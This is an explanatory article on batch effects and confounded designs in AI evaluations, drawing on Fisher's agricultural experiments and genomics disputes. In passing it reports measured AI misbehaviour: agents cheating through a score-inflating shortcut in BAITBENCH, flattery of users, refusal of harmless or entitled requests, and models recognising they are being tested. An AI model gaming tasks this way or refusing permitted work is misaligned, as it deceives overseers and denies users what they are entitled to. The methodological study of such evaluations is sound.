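# Batch effects and confounded designs in evaluations of AI model behaviour

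## What batch effects and confounding are

A batch effect is a difference between measurements that comes from the conditions of measurement rather than the thing being measured. The term comes from genomics, where laboratories process samples in batches, but the problem exists wherever measurements are made in groups. Batch effects do the most harm when combined with confounding, where the thing being compared changes together with the batch, so nobody can separate their effects. *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers* (Hermann, Hu and Mozer) gives the example of two teachers at two schools. If teacher X works only in school A and teacher Y only in school B, a gap between their pupils' marks may come from the teachers, the schools or both.

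People who test AI models often face the same problem as someone comparing those teachers. They want to know which of two chatbots flatters its users more, or refuses harmless requests more often, but they run each chatbot with different surrounding software, in a different week or with a different judge of the answers. Any of these differences can change the result.

### The parts of an evaluation

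An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives a model to measure what it can do or how it behaves. The models are mostly language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a typical behavioural evaluation, in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether six models treat opposing political views alike. The test items, or individual tasks, were 1,350 pairs of requests for help, each pair covering one topic from two opposing sides. A grader, in this case Anthropic's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5, then turned the replies into scores. Other testers use a simple program or human raters as the grader.

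Readers of an evaluation's final percentage seldom see the parts between the items and the grader. One is the prompt format, which is how a question is laid out and how the model must answer, for example with a letter or in free text. The research group Epoch AI compared four software packages that run the same multiple-choice science test and found differences in the wording of the instructions and in the default settings.

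Another is the harness, the software that builds the model's input, gives it tools, handles errors and ends the run. Many papers call it the scaffold. For a model that answers one question at a time, the harness may be a few lines of code. For an agent, a model that works through a long task step by step, it is a large program. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists what it controls: what goes into the model's input at each step, how the model calls tools, how the software reads the model's output, when to retry, how to shorten the record of a long task, and when to stop.

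The run date and the serving conditions matter too. Most testers reach a model over the internet, through a company that runs it on its own machines. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Timing can also affect results on a single machine. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists background processes, overheating processors and trial order among the things experimenters can mistake for a real effect. Its example of a bad plan is to run every trial of the old method in the morning and every trial of the new one in the afternoon.

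A batch is a set of measurements made under the same conditions, such as the same harness, day and grader. The six models Anthropic tested did not all run in the same batch. The two Claude models ran with extended reasoning off and with the Claude.ai system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a model receives before any conversation. Anthropic had recently added instructions on political even-handedness to that prompt. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran on low reasoning settings and without a system prompt. Grok 4 ran with reasoning on and its own system prompt, and Llama 4 Maverick ran with its own system prompt.

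On the main measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and GPT-5 scored 89%. The 5-point gap combines any difference between the models with the effect of a system prompt that asked only Claude to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not hold every factor constant and that it had found system prompts can appreciably change the measure. It also ran the Claude models with extended reasoning on and found no significant improvement. The system prompt could still explain the gap to GPT-5. It is much less likely to explain the gap to Llama 4, which scored 66%, because the prompt would have to add nearly 30 points, but this is a judgement about plausibility that the design cannot settle.

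### A score as a sum

Statisticians make the problem precise by writing a score as a sum of parts. For model *m* tested in batch *b*:

score(*m*, *b*) = overall mean + model effect(*m*) + batch effect(*b*) + interaction(*m*, *b*) + noise

The overall mean is the average score over all models and batches. A model's effect is the difference between its average score across all batches and the overall mean. A batch's effect is the average shift in the models' scores in that batch. If a harness inserts a line about being careful, and every model then refuses 4 points more often, the line has a batch effect of 4 points on refusals and no interaction.

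Interaction is a batch effect whose size or direction depends on which model is tested. Suppose the same line raised one model's refusals by 8 points and left another's unchanged. The average shift would still be 4 points, but neither model would have shifted by that amount. Changing the grader can also affect some models' scores more than others'. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of the political requests, and the even-handedness scores changed most for Llama 4. Unlike a uniform shift, a change that affects one model more than the rest alters the gaps between models.

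Some interaction between model and harness is an artefact of measuring performance in percentages, which cannot exceed 100. A better harness could add 5 points to a model that gives a good answer 70% of the time, but at most 2 points to a model at 98%, so a harness that helps both may appear to favour the weaker one.

Noise is the variation that remains when a tester reruns the same model and deliberately changes nothing. Language models usually pick their words partly at random. According to the International Network's guide, outputs vary even with the randomness setting at zero, for instance because a provider's machines process many users' requests together. Epoch AI tried several prompts and randomness settings with one model on the science test, which has 198 questions, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. Scores varied in the same range when Epoch kept the implementation fixed,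 so the differences may be noise rather than an effect of the prompts or settings.

Noise also depends on what the score is meant to describe. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. Repeated runs are enough to reduce noise when measuring accuracy on the test's own questions. An estimate of accuracy on all similar questions also varies by chance with the choice of questions, so the tester needs more of them.

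Averaging over more runs and questions shrinks noise toward zero but doesn't reduce a batch effect, because every extra measurement in the batch is shifted by the same amount.

### Four cells

In an invented test for flattery, a user insists on something false in each conversation, and the score is the percentage of conversations in which the model says it is false instead of agreeing. Higher scores are better. Model A scores 70 in harness 1, and model B scores 76 in harness 2.

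Subtracting one score from the other with the equation above removes the overall mean and leaves this:

6 = (model B − model A) + (harness 2 − harness 1) + difference in interaction + noise

Even without the interaction and the noise, there are two unknowns and only one equation. The models may differ by 6 points and the harnesses by 0, or the models by 0 and the harnesses by 6. Model B may even be 4 points worse than A, with harness 2 adding 10. All of these fit the two scores. The statistician Rafael Irizarry described the same algebra for gene measurements from humans and mice in *Is it species or is it batch?* (2015). In his example, a species difference of 7 and a batch difference of 3 fit the data exactly as well as 3 and 7, and so do infinitely many other pairs. No calculation can determine which pair is correct, because the data don't contain that information.

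Testing each model on more conversations measures the gap more precisely, but does not show how much of it comes from the models and how much from the batches. With 500 independent conversations per model, the 95% confidence interval around the gap is about 6 ± 5.5 points. With 5,000 it is 6 ± 1.7, and with 50,000 it is 6 ± 0.5. The two sources of the gap remain inseparable because each model was tested in its own batch, a problem called complete confounding.

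Now the tester runs model A in harness 2, and it scores 75. Model A gained 5 points from the change of harness, and model B leads by 1 point in harness 2. If the harness affects both models equally, B should also lead by 1 point in harness 1, with a score of 71. The original 6-point gap then divides into 1 point for the model and 5 for the harness. This is partial confounding, in which the models overlap in some batches but not in others. The data can separate the effects of model and harness if one accepts an assumption about the missing score, model B in harness 1. B's lead in harness 2 doesn't depend on that assumption, because both models were run there.

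The assumption is open to a test. The tester runs model B in harness 1, and it scores 66, not 71.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Gain from harness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| Model B | 66 | 76 | 10 |
| B's lead over A | −4 | 1 | |

With all four cells filled the tester has a crossed design, in which every model runs under every condition. Model B gains twice as much from harness 2 as A does, and the ranking depends on the harness. Averaged over the two harnesses, A stands at 72.5 and B at 71, so A is ahead by 1.5, while harness 2 is worth 7.5 points on average. The 6-point lead that B had at the start was therefore −1.5 for the model and +7.5 for the harness. (The interaction terms happen to cancel in that particular comparison.)

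With one score per cell, the apparent interaction of 5 points includes the noise in all four scores, so its standard error is twice that of a single score. At 500 conversations per cell, the standard error is about 4 points, and the reversal in the table could easily be due to chance. At 2,000, it is about 2 points, and chance becomes a poor explanation. Detecting an interaction takes considerably more data than detecting a difference of the same size between two scores.

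*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a crossed design in which three models took a customer-service test in each of four harnesses, and their ranking changed with the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in three harnesses and by three tasks in the fourth. GPT-4o tied with Haiku in one harness, tied with Sonnet in another and came last in a third. But each model attempted only 15 tasks in each harness, once each, so one task is worth almost 7 percentage points, and a couple of lucky results could account for much of this variation.

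In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four models in each of five harnesses in a simulated bank, with 156 cases per combination. Huyut counted a case as correct if the model neither broke a conduct rule nor refused something the customer was entitled to. One model ranked first of the four, at 93.6%, when a second copy of it reviewed its actions, and last, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its input. For another model, the harness made no detectable difference. The test for an interaction between model and harness gave p = 0.07, meaning that if the harnesses affected all the models alike, noise would produce a pattern at least this uneven about 7% of the time. Huyut treats this result as only suggestive.

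Interaction also limits how much extra test items can help in a design without confounding. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied a score that researchers compute from a model's internal activity and read as a sign of how well it recognises that it is being tested. He kept the task text fixed, changed only the wording around it, and measured four models under 36 combinations of wording. He then split the variation in scores by source (a variance decomposition) and calculated how reliably the score separates the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one wording, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would have raised it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would have raised it to 0.541. All four models faced the same wordings, so the design did not favour any of them. But the models' ranking changed with the wording, and adding items under one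 wording only gives a more exact estimate of the ranking under that wording. The sample was small, with four models from one family, and the size of the effect depends on the wordings Noël chose.

Testers often lack a complete grid for mundane reasons. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misbehaviour. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because the model did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best. The gap did little harm because the exercise did not aim at a like-for-like comparison, but it would have mattered in a ranking.

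### Comparing models and comparing complete systems

Whether B's original 6-point lead was an error depends on what the tester wanted to know. Suppose A's maker sells it inside harness 1 and B's maker sells it inside harness 2. A customer choosing between the two products needs only the original scores, 70 for the first and 76 for the second. The original design is therefore right for comparing the complete systems, although it was hopeless for comparing the models. The customer still cannot conclude from these scores that the model made the difference, or that B would stay ahead inside the customer's own software.

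*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) names a narrow version of the distinction, which concerns the template that wraps a prompt. It is a "controlled common-prompt comparison" if both models receive identical text, and an "operational checkpoint comparison" if each receives its own native template (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) say that a comparison of models in coding agents is valid when the harness is fixed, and they recommend that people who want to use an agent choose the model and harness as a pair. Epoch AI similarly uses a standard harness to compare models and the leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do.

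A harness difference is therefore an error in one comparison and part of what is being compared in the other. Most other batch differences are errors in both.

| What differs between the batches | Comparing models under common conditions | Comparing complete systems |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, tools, system prompt | Error | Part of what is compared |
| Reasoning setting | Error | Part of what is compared, if it is the product's normal setting |
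| Provider | Error | Part of what is compared, if customers get the model from that provider |
| Test items | Error | Error |
| Grader | Error | Error |
| A temporary fault on the day of the run | Error | Error |

The International Network's guide makes nearly the same distinction. It recommends that testers always judge outputs by the same criteria and with the same graders, but decide how far to standardise the way models produce those outputs according to the goal of the test. It allows this flexibility because a model's results with a prompt that works badly for it are weak evidence of what it could do. Using the same conditions for every model treats them equally, but those conditions may still suit one model better, which is another case of interaction. In the flattery test, model A does better in harness 1, model B does better in harness 2, and A does slightly better on average across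 the two, though adding a third harness would change that average.

Confusion arises when readers mistake one kind of comparison for the other. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* observes that people read the same composite score as a property of the model when comparing papers, of the benchmark when tracking progress in the field, and of the agent when deciding what to deploy.

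*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents cheat when a data-analysis task contains an optional shortcut that inflates the score. The Claude models ran in Anthropic's harness, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's, and four other models in the OpenCode harness, so comparisons between those groups confounded model with harness, as the paper acknowledges. To separate the two, Prasad and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode. In the matched runs, GPT-5.4's cheating rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Sonnet's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant once they had averaged over the task settings, and they concluded that the harness does not explain the differences between models.

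The numbers don't support a conclusion that strong. The two models changed in opposite directions, so the gap between them shrank by the sum of the two changes, from about 20 points to 9. The noise in the two changes also adds up, and the shrinkage may be chance. Sonnet cheated more than GPT-5.4 under both arrangements, but the reruns don't show whether the difference due to the models themselves is closer to 20 points or to 9.

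## How randomization and blocking arose and what they fix, from the 1920s

Agricultural researchers faced the same problem a century ago. In 1919 the Rothamsted research station in England hired Ronald Fisher, a young mathematician, to find out whether he could learn more from its records than the staff already had. A field trial compares crop varieties or fertilizers by growing them on neighbouring plots, but the soil differs from plot to plot. If variety A grows on the wetter half of a field and variety B on the drier half, the difference between their yields includes the effect of the soil.

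### Three rules for uneven soil

In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), Fisher's first requirement was replication, which means testing every treatment on several plots. The differences between plots given the same treatment show how large a gap the soil alone can produce.

Experimenters still had to decide which plots would get which treatment. They could repeat a fixed order, such as A, B, C, D, E, across the field. Fisher objected that fertility also changes across a field in a regular way, and that the two patterns often share features. One treatment may then repeatedly fall on more fertile ground. The experimenter will also misjudge the error, because the differences between plots with the same treatment no longer represent the differences that the soil creates between treatments. Fisher proposed randomization, which assigns treatments to plots by chance.

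Fisher tried randomization on data from a uniformity trial, in which every plot gets the same crop and the same treatment, so any difference between plots is error. The data were the weights of mangolds, a root crop, from 20 strips of land. Fisher shuffled 20 cards to assign five imaginary treatments to four strips each. From the differences between strips with the same label, he estimated the standard error of a single strip at 124.1 pounds. The true figure was 123.5. One shuffle could match that well by luck, but randomization guarantees that the agreement holds on average over all possible shuffles.

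Randomization lets the experimenter measure the error but doesn't reduce it, so Fisher also used blocking. He divided the 20 strips into four blocks of five neighbouring strips and put each treatment once in every block, in random order. A more fertile block then raises the results of all five treatments equally, so the comparison between them doesn't change. Blocking cut the remaining variance to about 55% of its earlier value.

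Fisher later wrote, in a note on *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), that experimenters had confused two aims, greater precision and a valid estimate of the error. According to Speed's *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (1990), when Fisher published that paper he could not have pointed to any trial designed and analysed by his rules. His evidence came from other people's trials and from layouts he imposed on uniformity data. Agricultural stations in many countries nevertheless adopted the rules within about ten years.

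### Student's case for balanced layouts

William Gosset, a Guinness brewer who published as Student, accepted blocking but not randomization. *Field Experiments in Economics* (Ziliak, 2011), a comment that firmly sides with Student, reports that by 1911 he was advising experimenters to grow competing varieties as close together as possible, because neighbouring soil is similar. He also thought that an experimenter who knows that fertility slopes across a field should use that knowledge.

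The layout at the centre of the dispute repeats the order A, B, B, A. Suppose fertility falls steadily across four strips, adding 4, 3, 2 and 1 units to their yields. A gets 4 + 1 and B gets 3 + 2, so the differences in fertility cancel out. A random draw could produce A, A, B, B, which would put A ahead by 7 to 3 because of fertility alone. Student therefore held that randomization usually makes the results more variable than a balanced layout does.

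Barbacki and Fisher (1936) tested this claim in *A Test of the Supposed Precision of Systematic Arrangements*, using the yields of 1,500 rows of a single wheat variety. They labelled strips of the field A, B, B, A throughout and found that "variety A" out-yielded "variety B" by 1.745%, although the two were identical. If chance had decided between A, B, B, A and B, A, A, B in each group of four strips, the standard error would have been 0.699%.

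This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares one actual error, from one field, with the typical error over many random layouts. A random layout would produce an error that large about once in 80 tries. Barbacki and Fisher's second finding is harder to dispute. An analyst who estimated the error of the systematic layout from the groups of four would get 0.659%, and one who used pairs of strips would get 0.897%. The design gives no reason to prefer either method, and both figures are far below the layout's actual error. Barbacki and Fisher added that Student's layout would have a drawback even if he was right about its precision. The variation that a balanced layout removes from the comparison reappears in the estimate of the error, so the experimenter overestimates the error and misses real differences.

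Student died in 1937, still convinced that the objection was more theoretical than practical. In *Note on some points in student's paper*, Neyman and Pearson (1938) explained parts of his last article that he had meant to revise. Half a century later, Speed had little doubt that Student was right about the objection and that the gain in precision outweighed the loss of validity.

In *An empirical comparison of systematic and randomized field experimental designs*, Piepho, Malik and Williams (2026) repeated this comparison using data from an old uniformity trial with 500 plots of wheat. They repeatedly assigned five imaginary treatments to stretches of 20 plots and counted how often a standard test at the 5% level falsely reported a difference between treatments.

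| Layout | Actual variance of a difference | Variance estimated from the trial | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random over all 20 plots | 0.103 | 0.103 | 5.2% |
| Random within four blocks | 0.083 | 0.083 | 5.0% |
| ABCDE EDCBA ABCDE EDCBA | 0.095 | 0.079 | 10.0% |
| ABCDE ABCDE ABCDE ABCDE | 0.065 | 0.089 | 1.7% |

Repeating ABCDE gave the most precise comparisons, as Student would have hoped, but its estimated error was too large, as Barbacki and Fisher had warned. Reversing every second block balances out a steady slope, but this layout did worse than random blocks. An experimenter could not have known in advance which of the two systematic layouts would suit this field. The systematic layouts gave false positives in 12 and 2 of 120 overlapping stretches, so the exact percentages are uncertain, although three other fields gave broadly similar results.

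A compromise is to draw at random from a restricted set of arrangements, and Fisher was open to this. When the statistician Leonard Savage asked him what he would do if a random draw produced a very regular pattern, Fisher said he thought he would draw again, and that ideally a theory would exclude such patterns beforehand. Piepho and colleagues tested a design of this kind, which draws at random from the 993 arrangements that give every treatment the same average position within its blocks. Its false-positive rate was 4.5%, but it was no more precise than ordinary random blocks.

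Fisher's side of the argument seems stronger for tests of AI models. Student could rely on fertility changing gradually across a field, but a tester who reaches a model through a provider seldom knows what changes on the provider's side, or when. Shuffling a list of runs also takes a programmer almost no effort.

### Run order, items and days

Suppose a tester compares two models, A and B, on the flattery test from the previous section. The simplest script runs all of A's conversations and then all of B's, so anything that changes during the day affects the two models differently. If the script shuffles all the runs first, chance determines which runs the change affects, so the change becomes part of the noise that the usual standard error covers. Fixed orders persist even in agriculture. *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments in agronomy* (Piepho, 2026) describes crop trials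 that use the same order in the first block at every site because it makes the plots easier to show to visitors.

Running both models on the same items is a form of blocking, with each item as a block. Hermann and colleagues show how much this can matter in an example with two models and five matched test conditions. One model scores 80, 25, 70, 45 and 35, and the other scores 10 points lower on average. If an analyst ignores the matching, the large differences between conditions obscure the gap between the models, and the test gives p = 0.53. But the second model scores lower in every condition, by 5 to 15 points, and an analysis of these five differences gives p = 0.003.

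The day can serve as a block too. Suppose scores shift from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the shift on any one day is the same for both models. The tester runs A on Monday and B on Tuesday. Each score includes its own day's shift, and the variances of independent errors add, so the difference between the models has a variance of 3² + 3² = 18 from the days alone. The standard error is √18, or 4.2 points, and as with any batch effect, adding items cannot lower it.

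Now the tester takes six days and randomly assigns three to each model. Averaging over three days divides the variance of each model's day error by three, so the difference has a variance of 3 + 3 = 6 and a standard error of 2.4 points. If both models run every day instead, the day's shift enters both scores and cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. One shared day is then enough, provided the day shifts both models' scores by the same amount.

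The next table adds the noise from a limited number of conversations, for models that score about 70 and 76.

| Design | Error from days | Total error, 500 conversations per model | Total error, 5,000 per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day for A, another for B | 4.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Three random days each | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Both models every day, no interaction | 0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

When each model is tested on only one day, running ten times as many conversations barely improves the result. The tester would not notice the problem, because the scatter among 5,000 conversations suggests an error of 0.9 points when the true error is nearly five times that. With a single day per model, the tester also cannot see how much results vary between days. Treating measurements that depend on one another as if they were independent is called pseudoreplication, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust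 large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists it among the common failures in research on language models.

The number of batches also limits what a significance test can show. There are 20 ways to assign three of six days to model A and the rest to model B. If the models were identical, each day's score would be the same under any assignment, so the tester can recompute the gap between the models for all 20 and see how unusual the actual gap is. Even if B's three scores all beat A's, chance alone would produce a gap that large in B's favour one time in 20. The p-value of this test therefore cannot fall below 0.05 without more days, however many conversations the tester runs on each day.

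### Sixteen coin tosses

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, applied this kind of test to language models to find out whether a document's format affects the program a model builds from it. Two fixed versions of OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, each turned five short verbal theories into sets of equations. One format presented the theory as connected prose, and the other put the same statements under labels for what to hold fixed, what to change and which way the result should move. Panossian predicted that the labelled format would make the two models' programs behave more alike.

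The experiment had 16 blocks of two slots, and each slot held ten calls, one for each combination of model and theory. One random bit per block determined which slot got the labelled format, and the other slot got prose. Panossian fixed the analysis plan before drawing the bits from NIST's public source of random numbers. Because the format was randomized only 16 times across the 320 calls, the analysis used one difference per block. The test recomputed the result for all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible assignments.

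The prediction failed. Panossian also checked whether a program was closer to the other model's program for the same theory than to that model's programs for the other four theories. The score stayed at chance, between 0.47 and 0.52, against a required 0.80. One measure did move as predicted. When a test changed two inputs together, the two models' programs for the same theory were more alike under the labelled format, but the effect was only about a tenth as large in an alternative analysis based on ranks.

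Panossian required 27 criteria to hold in two analyses and for two kinds of test, so failing that rule is weak evidence that format has no effect. The chance-level matching is more informative. The labels, capital letters, bullets and layout also changed together, so a success would not have shown which of them mattered. The study is useful to other testers mostly for how it counts independent observations. An analyst who treated 320 observations as independent would have claimed much more evidence than 16 random decisions can provide.

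### Two nuisance factors, or one expensive one

Sometimes two conditions vary at once. Suppose human raters grade the flattery test, and each can grade only one model's conversations per day. Testing every combination of two models, two days and two graders would take eight sessions. A Latin square takes four:

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Model A | Model B |
| Tuesday | Model B | Model A |

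Each model is tested once on each day and once with each grader, so a bad day or a harsh grader affects both models' totals equally. The evaluator should choose at random which model grader 1 scores first. When Fisher applied a five-by-five Latin square to 25 plots of mangolds, removing the differences between rows and between columns cut the error variance by more than half.

The Latin square requires fewer sessions, but it is reliable only if the conditions don't interact. If grader 1 is unusually harsh on Monday only, model A's scores drop, and the drop looks exactly like a difference between the models. A two-by-two square also leaves no scores for estimating the error, so the tester has to repeat it with new pairs of days. Statisticians disagreed early on about how far to trust the design. *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (2014) recounts how Jerzy Neyman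 infuriated Fisher in 1935 by concluding that randomized blocks were more valid than Latin squares. A tester using AI graders can usually avoid these problems by having each grader score every saved output.

Harnesses are harder to switch, because installing one and connecting its tools may take engineers a day or more. Farmers have the same problem with treatments they can only apply to a large area. Fisher's solution was the split-plot design, which assigns such a treatment to whole plots and divides each plot into smaller ones for a treatment that is easier to vary. A tester could randomly assign three of six days to harness 1 and the other three to harness 2, and run both models every day in random order.

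The comparison between models is then more precise than the comparison between harnesses, because the tester runs both models every day and day effects cancel. Each day uses only one harness, so day effects with a standard deviation of 3 points leave an error of 2.4 points in the harness comparison, however many conversations the tester runs. Day effects also cancel in the estimate of the interaction between model and harness, because the tester compares B's lead over A under one harness with its lead under the other, and measures each lead within a day. The analyst therefore needs separate error estimates for models and harnesses. Using the models' smaller error for both would make the harness comparison look far more certain than it is.

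### When the models don't all fit in one batch

With many models and a limited budget, a tester may be able to run only some of them on any one day. Statisticians call this an incomplete block design. Suppose A runs with a third model, C, on Monday, and B runs with C on Tuesday. A and B never share a day, but the tester can still compare them through C:

B − A = (B − C) − (A − C)

The day effects cancel inside each bracket, but the comparison is noisier because it uses four scores instead of two. Its standard error is √2 times that of a direct comparison with equally large runs. If the connection runs through several models, each extra link adds the noise of another comparison, so a chain of four links has twice the standard error of a direct comparison.

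A and B cannot be compared if no chain links them. If A runs with C on Monday and B runs with D on Tuesday, and nothing else links the two pairs, the design is disconnected. Any difference between A and B could then come from the days, as in the first cell-by-cell example of the previous section. Public leaderboards often have chains, but some of these chains depend on very few shared tests.

Plant breeders link blocks deliberately. In early trials they may have only enough seed to grow each new line on one plot, so they repeat a few established varieties, called checks, in every block. Piepho traces this design to the statistician Walter Federer in the 1950s. An AI tester can do the same by running a frozen reference, such as an unchanged model, in every batch. As with the checks, this assumes that a change in conditions shifts the reference's results as much as those of the models under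 test.

### Dividing up the variation

To choose between adding items, days or graders, evaluators need to know how much each contributes to the error. They can estimate this with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in scores among its sources. Hermann and colleagues give a small example in which three models each take a test on the same five portions of a data set. From the 15 scores, one can calculate that 40% of the variation (in squared deviations) lies between the models and 49% between the portions of data. The remaining 11% is interaction and noise together, which only reruns could separate. These percentages depend partly on which models are tested. If the three models were more alike, their share would be smaller even if the measurement had not changed.

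For planning, it is more useful to work out how each source affects the comparison. Piepho sets out the formulas for crop trials at several sites over several years. Applied to two models that run together on *D* days, with *n* conversations per model per day, the formula becomes:

variance of (B − A) = 2 × [model-by-day variance / *D* + noise variance / (*D* × *n*)]

The ordinary day effect is missing because it cancels. The interaction remains, and only more days reduce it. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 2 points. If each model has 3,000 conversations on a single day, the error of the difference is 3.1 points, and unlimited conversations on that day would reduce it only to 2.8. Spreading the same 3,000 conversations over six days gives an error of 1.6. With several graders or harnesses, each one's interaction with the models adds a separate term, which shrinks only as the number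 of graders or harnesses grows. The same arithmetic applies to Noël's result from the previous section, where extra wordings improved the reliability of a score but extra test items hardly did.

By 1935, Fisher had concluded that an experimenter who wants to predict results on other farms must treat the trial's farms as a sample. In that case, he wrote, "the interaction with farms supplies the appropriate estimate of error". Precision then depends mainly on the number of farms. Speed uses this point to criticize Fisher's earlier work, which concentrated on errors within a single trial, although yields often vary far more from year to year and from place to place.

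Whether an interaction counts as error depends on how widely the tester wants the result to apply. A tester who will only use harnesses 1 and 2 can report B's lead in each, and the difference between the two leads is a finding. But if the tester wants to say that B is better across harnesses in general, two harnesses are a very small sample.

### What design cannot fix

A crossed design can reveal an interaction but cannot remove it, so the tester still has to choose which harnesses matter.

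Other gaps come from missing cells. Once a provider retires a model, nobody can run it in a new batch. The tester can compare its old scores with new ones only through a reference that ran at both times, and without one the comparison stays confounded. Likewise, if a harness accepts only one vendor's models, the cells for other vendors' models stay empty. The tester can compare that vendor's models with each other inside the harness, or compare complete products, but cannot find out how another vendor's model would have done in that harness.

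Randomization and blocking don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Hermann and colleagues point out that an arithmetic problem posed as a story about pedometers and pomelos also tests reading and vocabulary. Lin cites a test of whether GPT-4 could reason about false beliefs, in which its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the scenario placed an object on a box instead of in it. Even with perfect randomization and blocking, either version would give a precise score for something other than an understanding of beliefs.

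## Genomics studies in which the groups were also the batches, 2002 to 2015

Several prominent studies broke Fisher's rules, even though the rules were more than 70 years old when biologists began measuring thousands of molecules at a time. In each of the four disputes in this section, the groups the researchers wanted to compare were processed under different laboratory conditions, so the groups were also batches, wholly or in part.

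A microarray is a chip that carries short pieces of DNA at thousands of known positions. Material from a blood or tissue sample sticks to the pieces it matches, and a scanner reads the brightness at each position. A sequencer reads millions of fragments from a sample, and software counts how many came from each gene. Either machine produces thousands of measurements per sample, all made on the same chip or in the same run, with the same supply of chemicals, by the same technician, on the same day. A change in any of these, or in the room's temperature or ozone level, can shift a large share of the measurements at once. The shift differs from gene to gene, so rescaling each sample to the same overall level doesn't remove it.

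### A blood test for ovarian cancer

In 2002 Emanuel Petricoin and colleagues, from a joint programme of the US National Cancer Institute and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reported in *The Lancet* that a pattern in blood serum could reveal ovarian cancer. The report received euphoric press coverage. The team used a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by their ratio of mass to electric charge and records a signal at each ratio. According to *Advances in Proteomic Technologies and Its Contribution to the Field of Cancer*, the test caught about 100% of cancers, even at an early stage, and cleared about 100% of women without cancer.

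The programme put its raw data online and later added two more data sets. The second came from running the same blood samples on a different type of chip, and the third from running new samples on that new type. Two outside groups independently noticed an odd result in the third set, where two positions on the mass scale, 2.79 and 245.2, were enough to separate every cancer from every control.

Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, explain why this result worried them. The instrument gives unstable readings at both positions, and 2.79 is far below the mass of a single amino acid, so the reading there should contain almost no information about the patient. If that reading separates the patients perfectly, the laboratory probably handled the two groups differently, and any such difference would affect the rest of the scale too. They used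 the low readings as a negative test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. They also found that 18 positions chosen at random separated the two groups in the third set almost perfectly.

The original team pointed to a successful replication. Wei Zhu and colleagues had chosen 18 positions that separated cancers from controls in the second set, and in a blinded test on the third set those positions separated the two groups perfectly. But random positions did nearly as well, and at 13 of the 18 the difference between cancers and controls had reversed. Baggerly and colleagues concluded that the reversals rule out a biological explanation. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they had also found calibration errors of about 3.9% in the second set and 2.5% in the third, so the same position may have measured different molecules in each. With or without a biological explanation,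 the replication does not support the test.

The argument then turned to how the laboratory had arranged the samples. The original team said it had randomly mixed cancers and controls on every chip, which would have prevented this kind of bias. By December 2004, however, the team had written on its website that the samples in the third set "were not randomized". Data from a newer instrument had an even worse layout, with all the controls run before any of the cancers. That instrument broke down partway through, which mostly affected the later runs. As a result, one signal was high in the healthy women and in the first half of the cancer patients, but not in the second half.

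The original team replied that this order was "explicitly planned into the study" and that they had never claimed to have randomized that experiment. Baggerly and colleagues answered that a claim of 100% accuracy is meaningful only if the experimenter has balanced or randomized known sources of variation such as run order. This seems right, because a planned order confounds the comparison just as much as an accidental one.

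Developers had already advertised a diagnostic test based on the work when the objections led the FDA to block its use until the developers validated it further. The critics blamed the study's design rather than the technology, and they did not rule out that blood carries signs of ovarian cancer. Nobody could tell from the data whether the algorithm had learned to recognise the disease or the day on which the laboratory processed the samples.

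### Ethnic groups and processing years

In 2007 Richard Spielman and colleagues compared gene expression, the amount of RNA that cells make from each gene, in people of European and Asian descent. They reported that the expression of 1,097 of 4,197 genes differed between the two populations, and that common genetic variants accounted for such differences.

Joshua Akey and colleagues replied in the same journal, *Nature Genetics*, that the laboratory had processed most of the European samples by 2004 and the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006, so the year of an array usually predicted the ethnic group. They then compared arrays from different dates within a single population, which excluded ethnic differences, and found more differing genes than in the comparison between populations.

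The second finding matters more than the first because an overlap between group and year shows only that the year could be responsible, and its effect might have been tiny. The comparison within one population showed that the effect was large enough to produce the whole result, though it doesn't prove that it did. There may also be real differences between the populations, but 1,097 is not an estimate of how many.

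The journal printed a reply from Spielman's team beside the criticism. Genetic variants offer a possible way around the problem. A researcher can check whether a variant changes a gene's expression among people of the same ancestry whose samples date from the same year. If it does, and the variant is more common in one population, the researcher can predict a difference between the populations without comparing the two sets of arrays. This works only for genes that have such a variant.

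### A genetic signature of long life

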